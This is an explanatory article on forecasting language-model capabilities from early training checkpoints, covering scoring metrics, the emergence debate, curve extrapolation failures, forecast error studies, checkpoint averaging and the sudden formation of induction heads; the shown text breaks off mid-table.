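# When training trajectories break capability forecasts made from early checkpoints

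## How a capability forecast is read from checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved during a training run. Developers of large language models routinely save checkpoints, and each one is a working model that they can test. A checkpoint forecast extends the trend across earlier checkpoints to predict a later point in the run. If test scores rise steadily from one checkpoint to the next, a curve through them gives an estimate of what the finished model will be able to do. Some researchers want this estimate to choose training data or recipes, while others want it as a warning, because a model could acquire a dangerous skill partway through a run.

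The forecast is accurate only if the trend in the early checkpoints continues. In some runs, a skill appears within a small fraction of training, or long after the model has mastered its training examples. In others, the model loses a skill it had shown earlier. In each case, we can extend the trend from the early checkpoints and compare its prediction with what happened.

The spacing of checkpoints limits what they can reveal about training, because anything that happens between two checkpoints is visible only as a difference between them. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) follows seven models of 150 million to 13 billion parameters, whose developers saved a checkpoint every several hundred to roughly a thousand training steps.

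### What a tester can measure on one copy

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that came next. Loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats, and a drop of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of the open Pythia models, reports that the loss of a 160-million-parameter model was 3.73 nats after 1,000 training steps and 2.68 after 10,000, so the probability of a typical correct token rose from about 1 in 42 to about 1 in 15.

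Loss averages over all kinds of text, so it reveals little about any single skill. To measure one skill, testers use a set of items with known answers, which they score in two main ways. Pass-fail success is the share of items the model gets right. Answer likelihood is the log-probability the model gives to the correct answer, whether or not it would produce that answer. If an answer has several tokens, testers add up their log-probabilities.

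Forecasters track the likelihood of the correct answer because the measured success rate can stay at zero for a long time, leaving no trend to extrapolate. Suppose the probability of a correct answer rises from 1 in 163,000 at one checkpoint to 1 in 22,000 at a later one. A test of a thousand attempts will almost certainly record no successes at either checkpoint, yet the log-probability has risen by two nats. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) measured this gap in small models. Answer likelihood passed the midpoint between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached the study's threshold for acquiring the task. At that midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%. A rising likelihood can therefore be an early sign of a skill the model does not yet have.

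### The argument that sudden gains come from the scoring rule

All this assumes that a model improves smoothly even while its score stays at zero. The best-known argument for this comes from a dispute about model size. Several groups had reported "emergent" abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that smaller language models lacked and larger ones had, with no visible gradual improvement in between. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jump often comes from the researcher's choice of metric.

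The paper's model assumes that loss falls smoothly as language models grow. The probability *p* of getting one token right equals *e* raised to minus the loss, so it rises smoothly too. But a test with five-digit answers gives credit only if all five digits are right, and if the digits are independent, the chance of that is about *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the score rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. On a test of 100 items, the lowest of those scores will most likely come out as zero. The expected number of wrong digits, 5(1 − *p*), falls linearly as *p* rises. The digits are not actually independent, as the paper acknowledges, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

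"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored the same outputs of GPT-3 models in two ways, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As the models got larger, exact accuracy jumped on answers of four or five digits, while token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct an answer, improved steadily. With more test items, every model in the family scored above chance even on exact accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing scoring rules (exact string match and a multiple-choice grade) accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had listed by hand.

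*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. It argues that some previously reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but it does not claim that language models cannot have them. One of its tests is also open to dispute. The test counts a BIG-Bench result as a jump if the range of the scores, divided by the square root of the median squared step between neighbouring models, exceeds a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, applies this test to four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 and the median step is 10, which gives 8.5. That is below the threshold, although the last step, from 20% to 90%, would ordinarily be considered a jump.

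A checkpoint forecast relies on the argument holding for one model over time, whereas the GPT-3 evidence compares finished models of different sizes. Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*, covers both cases by letting the models in the sequence differ in size or in training time. If a hidden score equals *a* log *s* + *b*, where *s* is either size or training time, and the test gives credit only above a cut-off, the graded result flips from 0 to 1 while the hidden score has no break. Zhao adds that a test with both easy and hard items can also mislead, because the total can stay flat and then suddenly climb if the easy items get worse while the hard ones improve. Smooth progress can therefore look sudden, but whether progress in a given run is smooth remains an empirical question.

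Scoring a multiple-choice test can weaken the relationship between a model's performance and its training compute. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) followed individual test items across five model families, including saved checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 models. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of items. That share fell to 40% when the probability of the correct answer was divided by the total probability on all the listed choices. Grading each item right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

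Whether a model gets a multiple-choice item right depends on how it spreads probability over the wrong answers as well as how much it puts on the correct one. With four choices, a model that puts probability 0.4 on the correct answer gets the item right if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, and wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong answer. A forecaster who extrapolates only the probability of the correct answer can't tell these cases apart. Above 0.5, no wrong answer can be more probable than the correct one, so 0.5 is a convenient threshold.

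So the premise holds often enough to be useful, but forecasters can't take it for granted. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the literature that well-chosen metrics make task scores less irregular but don't remove the irregularity entirely. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that answer likelihood itself can jump, based on two exam-style benchmarks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, attributes some, but not all, of the reported jumps to the metric.

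### Fitting a curve and extending it

The forecaster first chooses a metric that already changes across the early checkpoints. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, did this for OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints. They had the model read solutions written by stronger language models and computed 80 candidate metrics from its predictions. One was how often the solution's next token was among the model's five most probable tokens. They then fitted a curve to each metric over the first half of the early checkpoints and kept the metric whose curve best matched the second half.

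Forecasters next fit a curve to the checkpoint scores. They commonly plot the metric against the logarithm of training tokens, because gains tend to shrink as training goes on and each doubling of the data may bring a similar improvement. In a run with a fixed model and batch size, steps, tokens and compute are proportional, so any can serve as the axis. The simplest curve is a straight line in log tokens. Patel and colleagues use a power law, *f*(*t*) = *a* − *b t*⁻ᶜ, which levels off at *a*. A straight line fitted to log-likelihood has no ceiling. If extended far enough, it passes zero nats, which would mean a probability above one, so it can only be a local approximation.

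The forecaster then extends the curve until it crosses a threshold. The crossing point is the forecast of the onset, the first checkpoint at which the capability meets a fixed criterion.

Suppose, as an invented example, that every item in a test behaves alike and that the log-likelihood of the answer is −12 nats at 10 billion tokens, −11 at 20 billion and −10 at 40 billion, a gain of one nat per doubling. If the criterion is a probability of 0.5, or −0.69 nats, reaching it from −10 takes another 9.31 doublings. The forecast is therefore 40 billion times 2 to the power 9.31, or about 25 trillion tokens. If the skill in fact arrives abruptly at 80 billion tokens, that forecast is far too late.

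| Training tokens | Straight line (nats) | Straight line (probability) | Invented run with an abrupt gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −12 | 1 in 163,000 | −12 |
| 20 billion | −11 | 1 in 60,000 | −11 |
| 40 billion | −10 | 1 in 22,000 | −10 |
| 80 billion | −9 | 1 in 8,100 | −0.7 |
| 2 trillion | −4.4 | 1 in 78 | −0.7 or higher |
| 25 trillion | −0.7 | 1 in 2 | −0.7 or higher |

The forecast is late by a factor of about 300. A developer who plans to stop at 2 trillion tokens would conclude that the skill will not arrive in this run, because the line predicts about 1 in 78 for the finished model. The skill actually arrives at the next doubling. A forecast from pass-fail success would have been no better, because extrapolating from three zeros gives zero at every later checkpoint.

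The last step is to attach an interval to the forecast. The three invented points lie exactly on a line, so a program that estimates noise from the scatter around the fit would return an interval of zero width. Suppose instead that each reading has a known standard error of 0.1 nats. The slope then has a 95% range of about 0.86 to 1.14 nats per doubling, and the crossing point ranges from roughly 11 trillion to 80 trillion tokens. The line is extended so far that small errors in the slope become large errors in the crossing point. Even the early end of this interval is more than a hundred times too late. The interval accounts only for uncertainty in fitting the line and assumes that the slope doesn't change after the last reading.

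A curve can fit the early checkpoints closely and still forecast the final accuracy badly. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, using checkpoints up to 80,000 steps, and extended them to the final checkpoint at 1.4 million steps. Every curve fitted the early data with an R² above 0.9, but at the final checkpoint the curve based on loss missed the true accuracy by 9 percentage points, while the one based on their chosen metric missed by 0.3. They report errors measured against the final checkpoint and give no uncertainty interval for the forecasts in their main text. A developer in the middle of a run would need that interval because there is no final checkpoint to compare with yet.

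### How the trend can fail

In the invented run, the slope changes suddenly. This is an abrupt transition, a large change in a metric within a small fraction of training. The curve is still monotonic, meaning that it never reverses direction, so a forecaster who had checked every early reading for dips would have found none. People often call such runs non-monotonic, but the term is inaccurate, and a test for reversals would miss the most damaging case.

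A metric can also be non-monotonic in the strict sense, moving the wrong way before it improves. If the early readings had been −12, −12.5 and −13, the line would slope downwards and never reach the threshold, however well the model did later. The three Pythia models in *Copying Before Suppression* show this pattern on a test of indirect objects. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". Accuracy in choosing between the two names starts near one half, falls below it and later climbs almost to the maximum. At its lowest, the 160-million-parameter model was right 31.7% of the time and gave the wrong name about twice the probability of the right one. Anyone fitting the falling part of the accuracy curve would have forecast that the model would never learn the task. Its loss on ordinary text would not have revealed the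 mistake, because it fell steadily through the same stretch of training.

Sometimes only one reading is off. If the reading at 40 billion tokens in the invented series is one nat too high, at −9, the fitted slope rises to 1.5 nats per doubling and the forecast drops from 25 trillion tokens to 2 trillion. If that reading is one nat too low, the forecast rises to around 50,000 trillion, which is unreachable in practice. The same error at the middle checkpoint does not change the slope and shifts the forecast only slightly, to about 20 trillion if the reading is too high. The latest checkpoint, which forecasters tend to trust most, therefore affects the forecast far more than the one before it.

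An outlier makes the measured series non-monotonic only if it is large enough to reverse the order of neighbouring readings. When that happens, the underlying ability may still have risen throughout, or it may really have dipped, for example during a loss spike (a sharp and usually temporary jump in training loss). Researchers usually reduce the effect of outliers by averaging over neighbouring checkpoints. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a study of models that train on artificial data before they see text, does this for scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, where the differences of interest were a few points, smaller than the variation between checkpoints of a single run. Averaging also delays the detection of a real jump, because the first reading after the jump looks like an outlier.

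Finally, a real gain may later disappear. This is called regression, which means that the model lastingly loses a capability it had shown earlier in the same run. A regression is non-monotonic by definition. It may not show in the model's loss either. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) describes small artificial networks that classify very accurately early in training and settle at substantially lower accuracy after much longer training, even though their squared error is far smaller by then. Because these are toy systems, they establish only that accuracy can worsen while squared error improves.

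These failures can make the forecast date too late or too early. An abrupt transition or an early dip makes it too late. For a dangerous skill, this is the more serious error, because the model has the skill while the testing schedule still assumes it does not. A high outlier makes the date too early, as does a curve that flattens after the last reading but still reaches the threshold. The developer then tests for a skill the model does not yet have, which wastes effort and may make the next warning easier to ignore.

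A forecast can also predict a capability that the final model lacks. This happens when the curve flattens for good below the threshold, or when the model reaches the threshold and then regresses. The ratio of predicted to actual onset measures timing errors, like the factor of 300 above, but it doesn't capture this one. If the curve never reaches the threshold, there is no actual onset to put in the ratio, and after a regression the ratio can be perfect even though the final model fails the test. The forecaster therefore has to state separately when the capability should appear and whether the model should still have it at the end of the run.

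## How accurate forecasts are in ordinary training runs

We need to know how far forecasts miss in ordinary training runs to judge how much a sudden gain or a lost skill adds to the error. Most studies report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the misses, whether the forecasts were too high or too low. If a model scores 60% at two later checkpoints and the forecasts were 57% and 64%, the misses are 3 and 4 percentage points, and the mean absolute error is 3.5 points.

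### Test scores after the first fifth of a run

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* on 66 tasks scored by accuracy. They trained a small neural network on records of past runs to predict how new runs would continue, instead of choosing a curve by hand. The network's inputs are the run's accuracy on a task at each checkpoint so far, the amount of compute between checkpoints, and the probability that the latest checkpoint gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Loss averages over those tokens, so two checkpoints with the same loss can differ in which tokens they predict well.

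The records came from DataDecide, a public collection of training runs that differ in model size and training data. Six sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and 24 datasets gave 144 trajectories, each with accuracy curves for 66 tasks, or 9,504 curves in total. Hu and colleagues then tested the network on runs it had not trained on. Some differed only in seed from the runs it had trained on, and others used a new dataset. The hardest cases came from other model families, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which is only partly a transformer.

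In every test run, the network received the first 20% and forecast the remaining 80%. Its mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points. For comparison, Hu and colleagues used a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that converts average loss into accuracy:

accuracy = *a* / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀))) + *b*

Here *L* is the loss, and the other letters are constants that the forecaster fits for each task. A developer in the middle of a run would also have to forecast *L*. Hu and colleagues instead used the true loss at every future checkpoint, and the logistic curve's predictions were still off by 3.56 points on average.

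The logistic curve was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because it did not use the new run's early scores. Each task had a single curve, fitted to the training runs. On ARC-Easy, a science test, that curve overestimated a 150-million-parameter model and underestimated a 1-billion-parameter model. A version of the network that had the early scores but no information about loss achieved roughly 90% of the improvement. So most of the gain came from giving a flexible predictor the run's own early scores, and the token probabilities added the rest.

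The errors differ by a factor of ten between tasks. The table below gives them in percentage points. The constant guess is the task's average accuracy in the training runs, used for every checkpoint of every new run.

| Task | Constant guess | Logistic curve with true future loss | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
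| ARC-Challenge (science) | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

The network's error is over nine tenths lower than the constant guess's on HellaSwag, but only about a quarter lower on BoolQ, so an average over 66 tasks is a poor guide to any one of them. A developer who cares about a particular skill needs the error for tests of that skill.

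The network also gives an interval that should contain 80% of the later scores, and it contained 77.6%. Given the first 20% of two runs, the network correctly predicted which would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve.

### What a low average says about a rare jump

A forecaster can have a low average error and still miss the one event that a developer most wanted to know about. Suppose it misses by 1.4 points on 65 tasks and by 40 points on the other, because that skill appears right after the last observed checkpoint. The average error over all 66 tasks is then about 1.98 points, almost exactly the published figure. A jump halfway through the forecast period is even harder to see in the average, because the forecast is right until then.

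The interval's coverage is no more informative about a failure on a single task. If all 66 tasks count equally, each supplies 1.5% of the readings, so an interval that misses every reading on one task lowers overall coverage by at most 1.5 points. Coverage also doesn't record how large each miss was.

The test runs probably contained few large jumps. On the ten main benchmarks, the constant guess was off by less than 9 points on average, and no constant could have come that close if scores had often jumped by 60 points mid-run. The figure of 1.99 points therefore mostly describes forecasts of modest changes. It also comes from tasks where accuracy is the natural measure, and Hu and colleagues note that tasks where a model must write out its answer may behave differently.

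A network trained on past runs could predict a jump better than any fitted curve if the skill appeared abruptly, and at a similar stage, in many of those runs. The network could then learn to predict the jump while the new run's scores are still flat. Withholding 13 of the tasks from training did not raise the network's error on them, which suggests that it learns patterns that carry over between tasks. But if no earlier run had shown such a jump, the network would have no examples to learn from.

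*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by plotting models' scores against their loss on a validation text. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as loss decreased, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

This 39% describes trends across separate models, so it is not the success rate of forecasts made from one run's checkpoints. The models differ in size and training data, which a single run keeps fixed. Scores could scatter across models because their training data differ, even if each run improved smoothly. A plot of only finished models can also rise smoothly when the skill appeared suddenly in each run. The 39% is relevant to a forecaster who applies a curve from earlier models to a new run, as the logistic method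 does.

Forecast error can be small even when the trend is irregular. If a score fluctuates around 50% for the whole run, a forecaster who repeats the last value will miss by very little. This is how the same research group could find irregular trends in most tasks and later report an average error of two points.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the same task can look regular in one study and irregular in another. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first set of models but improved cleanly in the second, where the researchers used more answer choices. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in the second set only because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. Similarly, a short stretch of checkpoints within a run may show no trend because the loss has hardly moved.

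### Forecasts of loss and reward

Hu and colleagues worked with runs that had already finished. Recording a forecast while a run is still going is a stricter test. Li and Liu (2026) did this in *Meta Models* on 25 August 2026, for a public Marin project run training a model with 535 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active per token. They used TabPFN, a general-purpose model for predicting values in tables, and gave it 77 checkpoints from four smaller Marin runs and five readings from the large run, which was then 3.84% complete.

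The forecasts were of the loss on Paloma, a collection of texts from many sources, not of a capability. On the 14 later checkpoints scored, the mean absolute error was 0.0216 nats, or about 2% in the probability of a typical token. The Marin project's own scaling law, fitted to the same four smaller runs, had an error of 0.0576 nats. Without the five early readings from the large run, TabPFN's error was 0.0788 nats, worse than the scaling law's, so its advantage came from those readings.

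The nominal 90% interval contained all 14 readings, but they are successive points on one smooth curve, so this is closer to one success than to 14 independent ones. Li and Liu settled the scoring rules only after the first two readings had arrived, although the forecast did not change.

The test ended early. The public log listed the run as crashed on 24 September, and the last scored checkpoint was at 14.61% of training. The forecast loss for the finished model, 2.031 with an interval from 1.850 to 2.455, therefore remains unchecked. The loss at the last scored checkpoint was 2.2525, already inside that interval, so the forecast would have counted as a success even if the model had stopped improving there. The test is good evidence about forecast accuracy over the next tenth of a run, but very weak evidence about accuracy over the rest.

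*Meta Models* repeated the exercise on seven completed runs from another Marin suite. Including readings from the first 20% of each run cut the average forecast error for the remainder from 0.058 to 0.025 nats, but the forecast improved in only four of the seven runs.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasting methods on many more runs, 682 in all. These include 150 runs each of pretraining, fine-tuning (training an existing model further on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for its outputs). The other 232 come from individual users of the Hugging Face model library. The methods forecast the metric logged during each run, usually loss or reward, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether benchmark scores can be forecast.

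The forecaster again had the first 20% of each run, its settings, a description and parts of the code, and had to predict eight later points, up to the end of training. Because losses and rewards have different units, Zhao and colleagues divided each forecast's error by the error from repeating the last observed value. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of these ratios. A score of 0 means the forecasts were no better than repeating the last value, and a score of 0.66 means their error was typically about a third as large.

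| Runs | Logged metric | Best curve-fitting method | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Loss | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuning | Loss | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward or loss | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Hugging Face users | Mixed | 0.07 | 0.31 |

On smooth loss curves, a method that uses no information about the experiment forecasts almost as well as the best language models. With pretraining and fine-tuning combined, it scores 0.62, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.65 for Claude Opus 5. On reinforcement learning runs, fitting a curve is barely better than assuming no further change. Reward often measures success at a task, which makes it more like a capability score than loss is, so the low scores on these runs are a reason not to expect benchmark forecasts to be as accurate as loss forecasts.

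These scores come only from runs that finished. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 runs that later failed with 200 similar healthy ones to see whether forecasters could tell them apart in advance. At a point 2% of the training budget before the failure, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, while curve-fitting methods did no better than chance. With false alarms on one in five healthy runs, the best monitor caught 41% of the failures, excluding a monitor that used the same quantity by which many of the failures were labeled. Failed runs differ from sudden gains in skill, but both are rare departures from trend, and the methods that forecast ordinary curves well gave little warning of the failures.

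Some departures are predictable because the developer has planned them. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models and froze the token embeddings in half of the runs. The freeze began only after the first 20% of training, so the early loss curves could not show its effect. Picking the run that was ahead at that point identified the eventual winner in 46% of 36 pairs. Two language models given a description of the change were right in all 36. This was one change in one small model, but forecasters should still know the training schedule as well as the scores so far.

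### How much scores fluctuate between checkpoints

Every forecast error includes some noise that no method could have predicted. For loss, this noise can be very small. In the 72-run experiment, the final losses of runs that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of 0.006 nats. Test scores fluctuate more than loss, even within a single run.

*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* measured how task scores fluctuated in seven models trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and computer code. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, improved over the long run in most of the nine task categories, but its scores kept rising and falling from one checkpoint to the next in every category except translation. Answers to many individual items kept alternating between right and wrong until late in the run.

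The study summarizes the fluctuation as mean total variation:

MTV = (1 / (*m* − 1)) × Σ |*L*(θₜ₊₁) − *L*(θₜ)|

Here *m* is the number of checkpoints, θₜ is the model at checkpoint *t*, and *L* is its evaluation score (not its loss). The sum runs over all neighbouring pairs of checkpoints. For a single item scored 0 or 1, MTV is the share of these pairs in which the score changes. The study used only the last 20% of checkpoints, from which developers usually choose the model to release.

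Answers did not become consistently steadier as models grew from 150 million to 13 billion parameters, as measured by MTV or by a second measure that compares each output with the previous checkpoint's, regardless of whether either is correct. Developers therefore can't assume that the noise they measured in small models will shrink in a large one.

Across the last fifth of the checkpoints, the 13-billion-parameter model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 0.5 on mathematical problems and 0.6 overall. Ups and downs in different categories partly cancel, which makes the overall score steadier. If the multiple-choice noise follows a normal distribution, even a forecast of the exact underlying trend would miss single readings by about 2.3 points on average, which is more than the network's average error of 1.99 points. The comparison is rough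 because the models and tests differ, but much of the remaining error in ordinary forecasts may be noise.

### What averaging repairs

Developers can reduce the fluctuation by combining neighbouring checkpoints. In checkpoint averaging, they average each weight over the last *n* checkpoints and test the resulting model. Alternatively, they can take a majority vote of the checkpoints' answers to each item. Voting requires running every checkpoint and works only when there is a fixed list of possible answers.

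*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* explains why averaging weights should steady the score. If the checkpoints are close together, the score changes almost linearly between them, so the model with averaged weights scores about the same as the average of the *n* checkpoints' scores. Moving the *n*-checkpoint window forward by one checkpoint replaces the oldest score with a new one. This changes the average by only 1/*n* of the difference between those two scores, because the ups and downs within the window cancel.

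In the experiments, both methods reduced the flipping of single items, and larger windows, up to 20 checkpoints, reduced it further. Voting steadied individual items more, while averaging weights did more for the mean score. At one window size, averaging raised the 13-billion-parameter model's overall score from 47.7% to 48.3% and cut its standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.4 points. Averaging can improve a model, so a forecaster shouldn't mix averaged and ordinary checkpoints in one series, where the switch between them could look like a gain in skill.

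Averaging can greatly delay the detection of a real jump. Suppose a score jumps from 20% to 80% between two checkpoints and stays there. An average of the last 20 scores rises by 3 percentage points per checkpoint and takes 20 checkpoints to reach 80%. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, as in most of the 13-billion-parameter run, that is 20,000 steps. The effect of averaging weights is harder to predict, because the argument above assumes that neighbouring checkpoints are nearly alike, which may not hold during an abrupt transition.

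Averaging scores across a run's checkpoints also doesn't correct the error from unrepresentative test items, because every checkpoint is tested on the same items. It doesn't show how a run with another seed would have turned out, either.

### Telling a fluctuation from a change of trend

MTV alone cannot separate noise from progress, since a steady climb also produces differences between neighbouring checkpoints. For example, two invented series of scores, (40, 43, 41, 44, 42) and (40, 42, 45, 47, 50), both have an MTV of 2.5 points. The first ends only 2 points above where it began, while the second ends 10 points higher, which is the full sum of its steps. Comparing the net change with the sum of the absolute changes shows whether a score is trending or mostly fluctuating.

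To judge a single surprising score, the forecaster needs to estimate the noise from earlier checkpoints. If the trend is slow and the noise in each score is independent, the standard deviation of the differences between neighbouring scores, divided by √2, estimates the noise in one score. The forecaster can then draw a band of two standard deviations around the forecast and widen it for the uncertainty in the fitted curve.

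One reading outside this band is weak evidence. With normally distributed noise, about 1 reading in 22 falls outside by chance, so a developer who follows 66 tasks should expect about three such readings at every checkpoint. Two in a row on the same side of the band are much rarer, at about 1 in 1,000 for a given task, though they would be more common if noise persisted across checkpoints. Waiting for a second reading takes one checkpoint interval, which is a minor delay for most skills. For a dangerous skill, the developer can retest the first surprising checkpoint immediately, using new items of the same kind.

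Results on individual items give more information than the total score. Suppose a model gains 3 points on a test of 1,000 items. The gain could come from 100 items changing from wrong to right and 70 from right to wrong, or from 31 changing to right and 1 to wrong. If flips were independent and equally likely in both directions, the net change would have a standard deviation of √170, or about 13 items, in the first case and √32, or about 6, in the second. The gain of 30 items is then 2.3 standard deviations in the first case and 5.3 in the second. The first would be unremarkable for a developer who watches dozens of tests, but the second is hard to explain by chance. Items that share a passage or a method tend to flip together, so a careful tester would count them as a group.

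A real change should also last and should usually appear in answer likelihood as well as pass-fail success. A drop that recovers within a few checkpoints may be noise or the effect of a loss spike.

All these checks work better with more closely spaced tests, but tests take a lot of compute when a model must write long answers. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, called a probe, to estimate from a checkpoint's internal activity whether it would solve each item. On OLMo-3-7B, this cut evaluation time from about an hour to about three minutes. Given one item that the model solves and one that it doesn't, the best probe ranked them correctly about 79% of the time on average, but only 67% of the time on MMLU. Such a probe estimates what the current checkpoint can do, so a developer could use it to decide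 which checkpoints to test in full. A probe trained on earlier checkpoints may misjudge a skill that has only just appeared, so a flat probe reading doesn't rule out a jump.

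## Induction heads: a skill that appears within a short stretch of training

One such jump occurs early in the training of language models of almost every size. The model learns to predict the second token of a pair when the pair has appeared earlier in the text and the first token comes up again. Researchers know which parts of a model do this, so we can ask why the early measurements differed so much from the later ones.

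### How a model copies from earlier text

Most language models are transformers, which process a text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At every position, a head gives each token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and copies information from each token in proportion to its weight.

Suppose a text begins "Mira Voss arrived late. Mira", and each word is one token. The obvious next token is "Voss", even if the name never occurred in the training data. Two heads in different layers produce this prediction. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information forward, so the position of "Voss" also records that "Mira" came before it. In a later layer, an induction head uses this record to attend from the final "Mira" to "Voss",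 and raises the probability that "Voss" comes next.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can test it on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help. A standard transformer needs at least two layers to implement the rule, because the induction head uses the output of the previous-token head in an earlier layer.

### The bump in the loss

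Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, first connected these heads to a sudden change during training. The Anthropic researchers studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, saving checkpoints throughout one training run of each. They measured in-context learning, which here means how much better a model predicts as it reads more of a text, by subtracting the average loss on the 500th token of a passage from the average loss on the 50th.

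The score stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4 nats, which means a typical correct token was about 1.5 times as probable late in the passage as near its start. It then stayed there for the rest of training, at nearly the same level in small and large models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss on ordinary text fell visibly faster than before or after it, which left a small bump in the loss curve. For the large models, the window came perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. It did not coincide with any planned change in the training schedule. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

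A trend line fitted before 2.5 billion tokens would have predicted far too little in-context learning. If it were fitted while the score was climbing, it would have predicted a continued climb, but the score levels off at 0.4.

Some predictions got worse during the jump. Olsson and colleagues compared checkpoints from before and after it on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. The models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A test whose answers break patterns in the preceding text could therefore show a decline just as the model gains the skill.

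Changes that happen together need not cause one another, so the researchers altered the architecture to see whether the jump would move. To decide where to attend, a head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position in the text so far. In the altered models, each key was a blend of a token's own key and the key of the token before it:

*k*ⱼ (blended) = *s* × *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) × *k*ⱼ₋₁

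Each head learned its own value of *s*, between 0 and 1. With these keys, a single head can find the token that followed an earlier "Mira" without a previous-token head. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and models with more layers developed it earlier than usual. The timing of the bump and the induction heads shifted along with it.

The researchers also removed attention heads one at a time from trained models and measured the effect. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads.

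The causal evidence is much weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 checkpoints for the large ones, so two changes could easily fall between the same two checkpoints by coincidence. The blended keys also made less difference in large models. Models may also learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. This leaves open how much of a large model's broader in-context learning the copying explains, but it doesn't cast doubt on the sudden appearance of copying, which is what matters for a forecast.

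### Why the change is sudden

Training changes the weights in small steps, but the skill appears suddenly, probably because each part of the circuit is of little use without the others.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied this in small, fully controllable two-layer transformers. Each training sequence contained two labeled images of written characters, followed by a third image of the same class as one of them, which the model had to label. Labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model could succeed only by copying from the context. With five possible labels, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy first settled at about 50%, because the model had learned only to divide its guess between the two labels in the sequence. It then rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. A trend fitted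 to the plateau would have predicted 50% for the rest of training.

The paper explains the jump with a simplified model in which the output is a product of several quantities that the network must learn. We can see the effect with just three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose product should be 1, and a loss of ½(1 − *abc*)². Under gradient descent, the standard training method, *a* grows at the rate

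d*a*/d*t* = *bc* × (1 − *abc*)

and the rates for *b* and *c* have the same form. While *b* and *c* are tiny, *a* hardly moves, but each number speeds up the others as it grows. If all three start at 0.01, they develop as follows.

| Time | Each number | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000008 | 0.500 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
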